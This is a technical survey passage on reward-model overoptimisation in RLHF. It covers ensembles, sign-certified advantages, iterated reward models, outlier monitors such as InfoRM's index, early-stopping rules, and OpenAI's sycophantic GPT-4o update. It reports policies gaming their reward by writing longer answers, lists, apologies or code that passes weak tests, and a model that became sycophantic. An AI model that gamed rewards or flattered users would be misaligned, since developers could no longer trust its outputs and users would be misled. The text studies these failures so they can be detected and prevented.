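Wang and colleagues compared runs with and without the penalty under the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The run with the penalty used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and two other stabilising techniques, averaging the loss within each response first and squashing rewards into the range from −1 to 1. The other run used none of the three. On ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges open-ended answers, the run with the penalty scored 90.0 and the run without it scored 91.0. With a correction for style, the scores were 89.1 and 89.4. Scores did not fall when the penalty was removed, but the other two techniques were removed at the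 same time, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

With a 7-billion-parameter reward model and a different policy, training collapsed early, and the team recommends the KL penalty as an effective remedy. But all three runs in its published comparison include the penalty, so its effect can't be isolated. Adding the other two techniques one at a time moved the best checkpoint from step 350 to step 550 and then to step 950. With the second addition, the ArenaHard score rose from 48.7 to 50.8, while the style-corrected score fell from 46.6 to 45.8. The differences are small, but they fit the pattern expected when a policy improves the length or formatting of its answers rather than their content. In both comparisons, the researchers report the best checkpoint from before any collapse, so every score includes some early stopping.

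## Making the reward model harder to exploit

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, but it does not correct the reward model's mistakes. Moving the policy a long way on tasks that no verifier can check requires a better reward model. Researchers have tried lowering scores the reward model is unsure of, retraining it as the policy changes, and making it larger.

### Scoring with several reward models

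A reward model returns a number whether or not its training data contained anything like the response. But if developers train several models that differ only in their random seeds, the scores tend to lie close together for familiar responses and to scatter for unfamiliar ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this scatter as a measure of doubt. The obvious way to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ is to take their mean $\bar{R}$. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score instead,

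$$R_{\mathrm{WCO}}(x,y) = \min_i R_i(x,y),$$

and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$R_{\mathrm{UWO}}(x,y) = \bar{R}(x,y) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(R_i(x,y) - \bar{R}(x,y)\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose that four of five reward models give a response 1 point and the fifth, which has a flaw, gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1 and the variance is 4, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the uncertainty-weighted reward is 0. A sound answer that gets 1.5 points from all five models scores 1.5 under every rule. A policy trained on the mean would learn to produce the flawed response, while either cautious rule would favour the sound one. However, the cautious rules also lower the reward for a good response that a single model happens to underrate.

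Coste and colleagues tested these rules on open models, using Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The five members of each ensemble were trained on the same preference data and differed only in the order of the data and the initial weights of the scoring head, the final layer that turns the network's features into a score. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also made a second version of the data with a quarter of the labels wrong.

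At 12,500 samples, the end of the best-of-n budget, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models scored about 30 percent higher in gold reward than the average single model when the labels were clean, and 70 to 75 percent higher when they were noisy. Single models had over-optimised by then, so the ensembles' advantage over a single model stopped at its best point is smaller. Neither cautious rule for combining the ensemble's scores showed any over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy.

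The effect was weaker with PPO. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to stop over-optimisation, which lowered the gold reward considerably. The main benefit of an ensemble under PPO may therefore be allowing a much smaller KL penalty.

The variance among the five scores supports the explanation. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times during PPO training on the mean, but only about 20 percent with the variance penalty. Training on the mean evidently pushed the policy towards responses that one or two members overrated. Four members did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. The ensemble's gains also added to those from larger reward models and more data.

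### Errors that every member shares

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between members. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With independent errors, five members reduce the variance to a fifth. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 60 percent, and no number of members can bring it below half. The cautious rules have the same weakness, since a shared error causes no disagreement. If all five models in the earlier example had given the flawed response 6 points, every rule would have given it 6. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the trained policy converges to the one that the gold reward would produce. If the members share a bias, it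 converges to the one that their biased average would produce.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much of their error real reward models share. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, like Coste's.

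The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to their training data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But they often disagreed about the policy's own outputs. Two models with separate pretraining chose a different best response from the same 16 more than half of the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more, and tended to overrate the same responses. An ensemble whose members differ only in their fine-tuning seeds therefore gives less protection than its size suggests.

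Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles in best-of-n sampling on a summarisation task, using a larger reward model as the judge. Single 3-billion-parameter reward models achieved an average win rate of 85.3 percent against the starting policy. An ensemble with shared pretraining achieved 87.3 percent, and one with separate pretraining achieved 90 percent. Some PPO runs over-optimised whichever kind of reward they used, most often with single models and least often with separately pretrained ensembles, where it happened only at the smallest size. When the researchers also judged outputs with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen the preference data, they found more over-optimisation than with the judge trained on that data.

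In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which made numerical errors less likely. The researchers' explanation is that ensemble members disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad in their training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it.

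These checks used ensembles that averaged their members' scores. Only three of the five members, when used alone, led the policy to write lists half of the time, so a stricter rule for combining scores might have limited the lists. It would have done less to limit length, because every member encouraged long answers. Coste and colleagues' more hopeful results are probably due in part to their design, which treats the gold model's scores as the truth. If the gold model overrates long answers, an ensemble that learns to do the same appears to have made no error.

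Separate pretraining is also too expensive for most developers, and even an ordinary ensemble multiplies the memory needed for training. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one network three scoring heads and used the lowest score as the reward. The policy and proxy reward model each had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion. Under PPO with a single head, gold reward rose and then fell. Three heads did about as well as three complete reward models and took less time and memory.

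That comparison is a fairly weak test, because Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from adding a fourth member. The heads also use the same features, so they will all miss anything the shared network doesn't represent. Gleave and Irving reported in 2022 that disagreement between such heads was only weakly related to the reward model's errors on summarisation. Ahmed and colleagues suspect the task was responsible, and tested their own version only on general instructions.

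### Whether a small change would reverse the update

An ensemble of reward models estimates how uncertain a score is, but a training update depends on advantages, especially their signs, which determine whether a response becomes more or less probable. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how easily each sign could flip, using a single reward model and none of its training data.

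Most reward models compute a list of features $h$ from the prompt and response and then a score $r = w \cdot h + b$. If the advantage is a response's score minus the average score of its group, then

$$A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar{h}),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the group's average feature vector. Changing the weights $w$ by a vector $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta \cdot (h_j - \bar{h})$, which is at most $\|\delta\|\,\|h_j - \bar{h}\|$ in size. The smallest change that can bring the advantage to zero, beyond which its sign flips, therefore has length

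$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}.$$

The method, sign-certified policy optimisation (SignCert-PO), assumes that the weights could be wrong by up to a distance $\epsilon$ and replaces each advantage by its most cautious value:

$$\tilde{A}_j = \left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right) A_j.$$

If two responses both have an advantage of +1 and lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average features, their radii $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first advantage shrinks to 0.6 and the second becomes −1. The reward model scored both responses equally, but the policy will produce the second less often because its score depended on unusual features.

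The algorithm reverses the update in this way for a fixed share of responses, because it sets $\epsilon$ for each batch so that this share falls below it. The paper describes the method as giving fragile responses less weight, but in the experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, it reversed the direction of the update for 40 percent of responses.

Ono and colleagues compared it with several other methods. The table gives percentage win rates against human-written or reference answers for four of their six settings. Dr.GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, and AdvPO is an earlier method that estimates a single reward model's uncertainty partly from that model's training data.

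| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

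The gain is large for the weakest model and small for the strongest, where the difference between 91.2 and 89.9 is within the variation between seeds. In the second column, SignCert-PO did no better than plain Dr.GRPO, and BSPO (the method that marks unsupported tokens) easily beat both. On instruction following, ordinary training made the 1.5-billion-parameter model worse, while SignCert-PO improved it. Every method's settings were tuned by the gold win rate, which is fair between methods but impossible for a developer without a gold model.

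For the Pythia policy, gold reward under Dr.GRPO peaked at a KL divergence near 100 nats and then collapsed. Even that peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final gold reward, so perfect early stopping would not have closed the gap. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50 percent under Dr.GRPO but stayed around 60 percent under SignCert-PO. With a very small KL coefficient of 0.001, however, gold reward collapsed under both methods.

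SignCert-PO adds almost nothing to the time per step, and it helped most when the reward model had little preference data. Although the formula considers only changes to the final weights, the radius also predicted fairly well which signs would survive random changes to the whole reward model (a rank correlation of 0.72). But the radius only measures how easily changes to the weights can flip a sign. If a reward model has learned a strong preference for lists, small changes to its weights will not reverse that preference, and the policy will keep learning to write lists.

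### Retraining the reward model between rounds

New labels can correct even a reward model's high-confidence errors, provided they cover the responses where those errors occur. In iterated RLHF, developers collect preferences on the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimise again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions for simulating RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided labels for 1,000 instructions in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and each round used 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

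They varied what each round inherited from earlier ones:

- **Preference data.** The new reward model learned from the newest labels only, from all labels so far, or from a sample of all rounds that kept the total constant.
- **Reward function.** The policy trained on the newest reward model, on the mean or minimum of all reward models so far, or on a single model made by averaging their weights.
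- **Starting policy.** Each round began from the original fine-tuned model, from the previous round's final policy, or from a model whose weights lay between the previous round's start and finish.

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth round, every way of handling the preference data kept it positive at the same distance, provided that each round restarted from the original model. Using all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model had four times as many labels as the first. But runs that used only the newest 1,000 labels also avoided the collapse, so labels on the current policy's responses help even when their number stays the same.

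Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the responses annotators had labelled. Each new reward model covers the kinds of responses the last policy produced, but the next round of optimisation can move the policy beyond them.

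Combining old and new reward models brought little benefit at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, taking the mean or minimum across all the models worked considerably better and came close to pooling all the labels. The choice of starting policy made a bigger difference. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four despite new reward models. The researchers attribute this partly to a loss of entropy, because after so much optimisation the policy's outputs varied too little for a better reward model to help. Starting from a point between the two policies gave steady gains on average but did not fix the runs that had over-optimised badly.

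However, restarting means the policy has to repeat all its training in each round. It loses the useful behaviour it had learned along with the bad, and only the improved reward carries over. Wolf and colleagues suspect that starting from an intermediate point could catch up with restarting given more rounds or larger reward models, but they did not run the extra rounds.

The formula that Gao and colleagues derived for training in several rounds predicts a gain from renewing the reward model if each round continues from where the last one stopped, but that schedule did worst here. This result doesn't quite refute the formula, because it divides a fixed distance into short rounds, whereas these rounds were long enough for the policy to over-optimise in each one. If the policy carries over between rounds, each round needs to end while the current reward model is still reliable.

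### Updating the reward model at every step

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates the reward model after every training step without new labels, which would be impractical to collect that often. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as its text. Hidden states are the internal numbers a network computes for each token, and they change as the policy trains, even when the text stays the same.

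One motivation was a collapsed training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy came to apologise persistently. To see whether hidden states could reveal such behaviour, the researchers sorted responses by hand into exploits and normal answers and compared the policy's hidden states for each. Average similarity was 0.67 among exploits, 0.75 among normal answers and 0.45 between the two groups. The hidden states therefore contain information that could help a reward model distinguish exploits from normal answers.

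R2M uses that information as follows:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the program saves the hidden states of its last layer.
2. An attention module condenses these states into one vector, and the reward model blends it with its own representation of the response before computing a score. The blend starts with no weight on the policy's states and raises it to at most 30 or 40 percent.
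3. The policy trains on the scores as usual.
4. The program takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treats them as a preference pair, and updates the attention module and the scoring head. The rest of the reward model stays frozen.

The update also includes a term meant to spread out the scores within a group. The term standardises the scores first, so doubling every gap between them leaves its value unchanged. It instead rewards one response standing out from the others.

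With Llama-3-8B as the policy and GRPO as the algorithm, R2M raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5 to 35.6 percent. With RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others, the win rate rose from 28.4 to 34.5 percent. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the RLOO win rate to 25.4 percent, so the hidden states seem to matter. Average answers also became shorter, which is evidence against the simplest exploit, writing longer answers. The reward model's accuracy on separate preference pairs rose from 72.3 percent to between 77 and 79 percent.

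The fourth step is the weak point because the preference labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the model overrates apologies, the apologetic response is labelled as the better one and the update reinforces the mistake. The model is perhaps most likely to order two responses correctly when they have the highest and lowest scores in a group, which would explain how such labels can help. On summarisation, though, retraining only the scoring head on self-made labels, without hidden states, lowered the win rate from 75.3 to 66.9 percent, while the full method raised it to 81.6 percent.

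Huang and colleagues use the apologies to illustrate the problem but don't show that R2M stops them. They also don't plot gold reward against proxy reward over a training run. They point out that policies trained with R2M moved further from the reference model, earned more reward and still did better on benchmarks. This is good evidence that the reward is more useful, but it doesn't show whether over-optimisation begins later or is less severe. The higher reward means little by itself, because R2M changes the reward model that assigns it.

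### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues' scaling laws predict that a larger reward model will postpone the peak in gold reward. Their largest proxy reward model had 3 billion parameters. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 preference pairs and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, scores rose steadily with reward model size, from 92.0 for the smallest to 95.2 for the largest. The policies trained with these models differed more than the scores suggest. The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard when the benchmark corrected for style features such as length and formatting. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the policy's score dropped substantially after this correction.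 Its reward had risen mainly because its answers were getting longer, whereas answer length was much more stable with the largest model. The largest model also gave about 3 percent higher accuracy on AIME 2025, while results on code differed by less than 1 percent.

A small reward model seems to rely more on how an answer looks, since that is easier to judge than whether it is right. To counter this, the team built some of the training pairs by rewriting a prompt so that it was slightly off topic and having a stronger language model answer the altered version. That answer became the rejected response to the original prompt, and a weaker model's answer to the original became the preferred one. The more polished response in these pairs is often the wrong choice, so the reward model has to check whether each response answers the question.

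The choice of starting model mattered as well as its size. A reward model built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, which its developers had trained mainly for reasoning, scored 91.7 on RewardBench with its reasoning mode off and only 46.4 with it on. One built on the older Qwen2.5 of the same size scored 93.2. Starting from a 72-billion-parameter model that had extra training on 15 million preference pairs helped early on, but the final score of 94.1 was slightly lower than that reached from the same model without the extra training.

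It is less clear whether to use a fixed budget for one large reward model or several small ones. Ono and colleagues compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones of comparable total size. Training against the single model with plain Dr.GRPO gave better results in all four summarisation settings. On general instructions, the ensemble did better at both policy sizes, but it improved on the starting policy at only one of them, by half a point.

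RewardBench scores aren't enough to make such choices either. Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always produce the best. Most of their candidates scored above 90, where small differences are weak evidence of how easily a policy can exploit a reward model. They therefore had to train policies against the candidates and compare the results with and without the style correction.

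## Stopping training before true quality falls

Better reward models postpone the fall in gold reward, but with many of them it still happens if training goes on long enough. A developer can instead stop training near the peak and keep that policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked much like a KL penalty, and it requires no change to the reward or the training algorithm. But the developer has to find the peak, which isn't visible in the training reward.

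### The procedure

Early stopping takes four steps:

1. Choose a signal other than the training reward, such as accuracy on a benchmark.
2. Save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals and measure the signal on each one.
3. Stop when the signal has fallen by more than noise would explain.
4. Return to the checkpoint with the best score and test it again on new items.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a version of this procedure at ByteDance's AI research group, Seed. They tested a checkpoint every 100 steps, kept the best one from each run's first 4,000 steps, and then compared these checkpoints across runs on a harder test set.

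The second test matters because the highest-scoring checkpoint's score is partly due to luck. Suppose 40 checkpoints each have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 2.2 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 40 scores would be 4.8 points too high on average. Checkpoints from the same run tend to fail on the same questions, so the real bias is smaller, but it is still upward.

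*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) measured how much checkpoint selection improves accuracy. In 75 fine-tuning runs, the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points. But in 60 runs on mathematics, choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 300 validation examples beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points on new questions (confidence interval −0.33 to +0.35). Choosing by validation loss was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. In supervised runs like these, the last checkpoint is usually among the better ones, so the last checkpoint of an over-optimised policy should be easier to beat. Still, a few hundred test items are too few to separate checkpoints that differ by less than a point, and selecting by a poorly chosen signal can be worse than not selecting at all.

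### Deciding that a fall is real

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for cloud platforms where many customers share the same processors. When a training job's evaluation score falls twice in a row, the platform ends the job, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint.

EvalStop was tested in a simulator with 200 jobs at a time, 80 percent of them RLHF. In 60 percent of the RLHF jobs, the evaluation score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through and then fell. In the other RLHF jobs, it kept rising. Of the jobs EvalStop ended, 98 percent were over-optimising (precision), and it ended 99 percent of all over-optimising jobs (recall). A rule that waited for the training loss to level off ended only 38 percent of them.

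The simulator in these experiments generated every curve from a formula, without training a language model. The over-optimising curves were modelled on Gao and colleagues' results. The formula makes the training loss level off at the same point in both kinds of job, so the loss's poor performance is partly a result of that assumption. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on records of real training runs.

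The paper also reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5 percent, which it describes as the share of healthy RLHF jobs that EvalStop ended. That description seems to be wrong. Another competing rule ends every RLHF job at a fixed point, so its rate should be 100 percent by this definition, but the paper reports 64.5 percent. The figures fit if the denominator also includes the other fine-tuning jobs, which that rule never ends. Among healthy RLHF jobs alone, EvalStop's rate is a little over 2 percent, which is still low.

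EvalStop's savings depend on how often the platform evaluates. With a check after every 15 percent of a job, the second decline typically comes when the job is about 90 percent complete, and EvalStop saved 9.9 percent of the planned compute. Checking every 5 percent saved 24 percent, and checking every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent. Noise in the scores lowers accuracy gradually. With simulated falls of between 0.1 and 0.3, precision was 91 percent and recall 89 percent at a noise level of 0.05, while at 0.12 precision was 81 percent and recall 70 percent.

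Frequent checks make false alarms more likely, a problem these simulations mostly avoid because their healthy jobs keep improving. If a policy's true quality has levelled off and its scores vary only by chance, any three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order, which triggers the rule. Over ten checks, the chance that this happens at least once is 77 percent. Stopping on a plateau does little harm if the policy has finished improving, but some runs pause and then improve again. A safer rule would stop only when a score falls below the best so far by more than, say, two standard errors. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest thresholds that account for the uncertainty in the scores.

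### Choosing the signal

No signal is both cheap and trustworthy. The main candidates compare as follows:

| Signal | Cost of checking a checkpoint | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | High, since people must read new responses each time | Too noisy to show small declines |
| Benchmarks | Moderate for short answers, high for long tasks | Cover only what their designers thought of testing |
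| Second reward model | Low once trained | May share the first model's errors |
| KL budget | Almost nothing | The right limit varies between set-ups |
| Statistics of the policy's outputs | Usually low | Can change for good reasons as well as bad |

Human ratings are the closest measure of what RLHF is meant to improve, but detecting a small difference takes many of them. When ByteDance's annotators compared two versions of the 150-billion-parameter model, one led by 3.2 points overall, a difference unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.01$). The ratings were much less conclusive within single domains, where a 3.8-point lead in coding had $p = 0.12$ and a 2.8-point lead in knowledge had $p = 0.41$. A decline of the same size between two checkpoints would be just as hard to confirm, and a developer would need to check for one many times during a run.

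Automatically scored benchmarks need fewer resources, except when each test item is a long task. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes supervised runs in which each full evaluation put an agent through four benchmarks, so the researchers evaluated only four checkpoints per run. Evaluation loss would have been a quick substitute. In three runs it reached its minimum near step 600 and then rose, but two of the three policies scored best on the benchmarks at the final step, 1,396. Stopping at the minimum loss would have been right for only one of the three runs.

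A second reward model, trained on other preference data, can score every checkpoint quickly, but it is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it should also be pretrained separately, and even then both models can inherit a bias that their annotators shared. A stronger judge from another developer is an alternative, and using it only at intervals keeps the cost manageable. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gold judge cost twenty times as much as the training judge. If the training judge scores 1,000 responses at every step, having the gold judge score 1,000 responses every 20 steps only doubles the total scoring cost.

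A KL budget ends the run once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference model. The training program can estimate this distance from probabilities it already computes, but a developer can't tell from the distance alone where true quality peaks. Gold reward peaked near 100 nats for Ono and colleagues' Pythia policy, while in Wolf and colleagues' first round it collapsed beyond about 200. Larger reward models move the peak further out. The developer therefore has to calibrate the budget on an earlier run, using a better measure of quality, and recalibrate it when the reward model or the prompts change. Stopping after a fixed number of steps has the same weakness.

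Statistics of the policy's outputs include the length of its responses and their entropy, which measures how varied they are. Entropy fell throughout ByteDance's training, which is a reason for concern about diversity, but a curve that declines from the first step can't be used to decide when to stop. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) combines a statistic of this kind with the reward. It ranks checkpoints by their average reward on the training prompts where the policy was least certain of its answers, using only data already in the training log. The ranking still relies on the training reward, though, so it may help to find a policy that generalises well but can't reveal a flaw in the reward.

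### Looking for outliers inside the reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues, in *InfoRM* (2024), use a more elaborate statistic, which depends on a special reward model. InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a short vector $s$, of 128 numbers in the best-performing version, and computes the score from that vector alone. For a preferred response $a^+$ and a rejected one $a^-$, training minimises

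$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(s^+) - r(s^-)\bigr) + \beta \sum_{a \in \{a^+,\, a^-\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(s \mid x, a) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the second, $p(s \mid x, a)$ is the distribution from which the model draws the vector. This term grows with the amount of information the vector carries about the text, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that information is penalised. Keeping information can lower the total loss only if it helps to predict preferences, so the model should learn to discard details such as length.

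In experiments with 7-billion-parameter policies, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained against InfoRM in 54.5 percent of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and the policy trained against an ordinary reward model in 12 percent. When the second policy was also trained with a KL penalty, the figures were 49 and 19.5 percent. Policies trained against InfoRM also wrote shorter answers.

The compressed vectors also provide a warning signal, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). Computing it takes four steps:

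1. Collect responses from the starting model and the current policy, and convert each one into its InfoRM vector.
2. Sort the policy's vectors into clusters $C_1, \dots, C_n$ and find the centre of each.
3. Measure the distance $d_i$ from each centre to the nearest response from the starting model.
4. Add up the distances, weighted by the number of responses in each cluster:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_i|\, d_i.$$

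A small group of very unusual responses can dominate the index. If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.5 from the starting model's responses, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a separate cluster at a distance of 8, the index rises to 125.

When a policy was trained on an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 check responses for excessive caution, missed user intent, and meaningless repetition. Most of the responses it flagged lay far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's internal features. InfoRM only monitored this run, so developers can use it to monitor a policy trained on a different reward. An ordinary reward model can't replace it as the monitor, because outliers among that model's internal features did not reliably correspond to exploits.

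Miao and colleagues' rule stops a run automatically when the latest change in the index is more than 10 times the average of all earlier changes. The rule detects sudden jumps but is slow to detect steadily accelerating growth. If the change doubled at every check, the run would not stop until the eleventh check, when the latest change was 1,024 times the first. The researchers acknowledge that the index lags behind events and that computing it requires generating extra responses. They do not report the quality of the checkpoints the rule selects.

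In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) later replaced CSI. They found that its ordinary distance measure left exploits and normal responses heavily overlapping. Their new measure uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the starting model's responses vary in each direction. A shift of 3 units counts as 6 in a direction where those responses have a standard deviation of 0.5, and as 1 where the standard deviation is 3. The method flags a response if, under a normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of the starting model's responses would have a greater distance, and it tracks the share flagged during training. With ordinary reward models, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. The researchers tested the underlying pattern, that exploits appear as outliers, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on fifteen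 datasets.

The same experiments show that InfoRM doesn't remove the need to stop training early. On prompts that test harmlessness, policies trained against it still declined late in training until the researchers added a penalty on outliers.

Both measures detect responses that are unusual for the starting model, so a policy that learned a better way to answer could also produce outliers. If the starting model already used an exploit in one response out of a hundred, the policy's responses with that exploit would have a close neighbour among the starting model's, and CSI could stay low even if the policy came to use the exploit every time. GPT-4's labels also cover only the kinds of exploit that the researchers told it to look for.

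### When rewards fail at different times

A run that mixes several rewards may have no single peak to find. ByteDance's runs used PPO with three kinds of reward:

- For tasks such as programming, a verifier scored the response.
- For mathematics and other reasoning tasks with a known answer, a generative reward model compared the response with that answer.
- For tasks such as creative writing and role play, which have no correct answer, the generative reward model compared the response with a reference. The reference was the best of several responses from the starting model, as chosen by a Bradley–Terry reward model, so this reward rests on preference alone.

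For the first run, the researchers added five million new prompts to the million they already had. The overall test score peaked at 37.7 near step 3,500, then gradually declined. The smaller model had reached the same score with only the original million prompts. The researchers found that the policy had learned syntactic patterns that raised its reward without improving its answers, so they filtered the prompts.

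Scores improved throughout training only on tasks with verifiers. They peaked at about step 2,800 on tasks judged against known answers and at about step 2,100 on tasks judged by preference alone. The overall score was highest at step 3,500, about 1,400 steps after scores on the preference tasks had begun to fall.

An overall score is a weighted average of the scores in each group, so it peaks when the weighted gains and losses cancel. The stopping point therefore depends on the composition of the test set as well as on the policy. Suppose that over the next 100 steps the verifier tasks will gain 0.3 points, the known-answer tasks will lose 0.1 and the preference tasks will lose 0.2. If the groups have equal weights, the average has just reached its peak. If preference tasks make up half of the test set and the other groups a quarter each, the average for the same policy is already falling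 by 0.05 points per 100 steps, so it peaked earlier.

Any single stopping point for such a run is therefore a compromise. Stopping at step 2,100 gives up later progress in coding, while stopping at step 3,500 leaves creative writing worse. A developer who plots only the average won't see this trade-off, so each domain needs its own curve. Developers can instead give the rewards separate stopping points, as DeepSeek did by limiting preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training.

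ByteDance's step counts are specific to its own models and prompts. Each reward also scored different tasks, so creative writing might decline early under any reward. The paper is inconsistent about mathematics, listing it in one place among the abilities that rose and then fell, and in another among those that improved steadily. The researchers say that the early decline under preference rewards could reflect overfitting or reward hacking. To distinguish the two, they would have needed the preference reward's scores on new prompts.

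The continued gains on verifier tasks may also overstate the improvement in true quality. ByteDance measured coding performance with unit tests, which also provided the training reward. A policy that learned to pass weak tests with faulty code would have raised both the reward and the measured performance.

### When the stopping signal is itself a proxy

A benchmark that never contributes to the reward can still shape the policy. Developers usually use it to compare learning rates, prompt sets and reward models as well as checkpoints, and they keep whatever scores best. With 25 runs of 40 checkpoints each, they are choosing among 1,000 candidates. In the earlier example of equally good checkpoints and 500 questions, the winner's score would overstate its true accuracy by an average of about 7.2 points, up from 4.8.

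Using more questions reduces this luck, and testing on new, similar questions reveals it. Neither helps with a systematic flaw in the scoring. If the benchmark's judge scores long answers too highly, choosing among 1,000 candidates will favour long-winded ones, and new questions marked by the same judge will favour them too. ByteDance's second test set guards against luck to some extent, although it shares some prompts with the first. The separate human ratings are a better guard against flaws in automatic scoring.

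The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed several checks of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

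The expert testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy either, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their doubts against good results from offline tests and a user trial, and launched the update. The rollout finished on a Friday. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began a full rollback to the previous version.

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics it uses in such trials, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings. If users rate agreeable answers highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in a trial that measures those ratings. The testers' impressions were less precise but did not depend on them.

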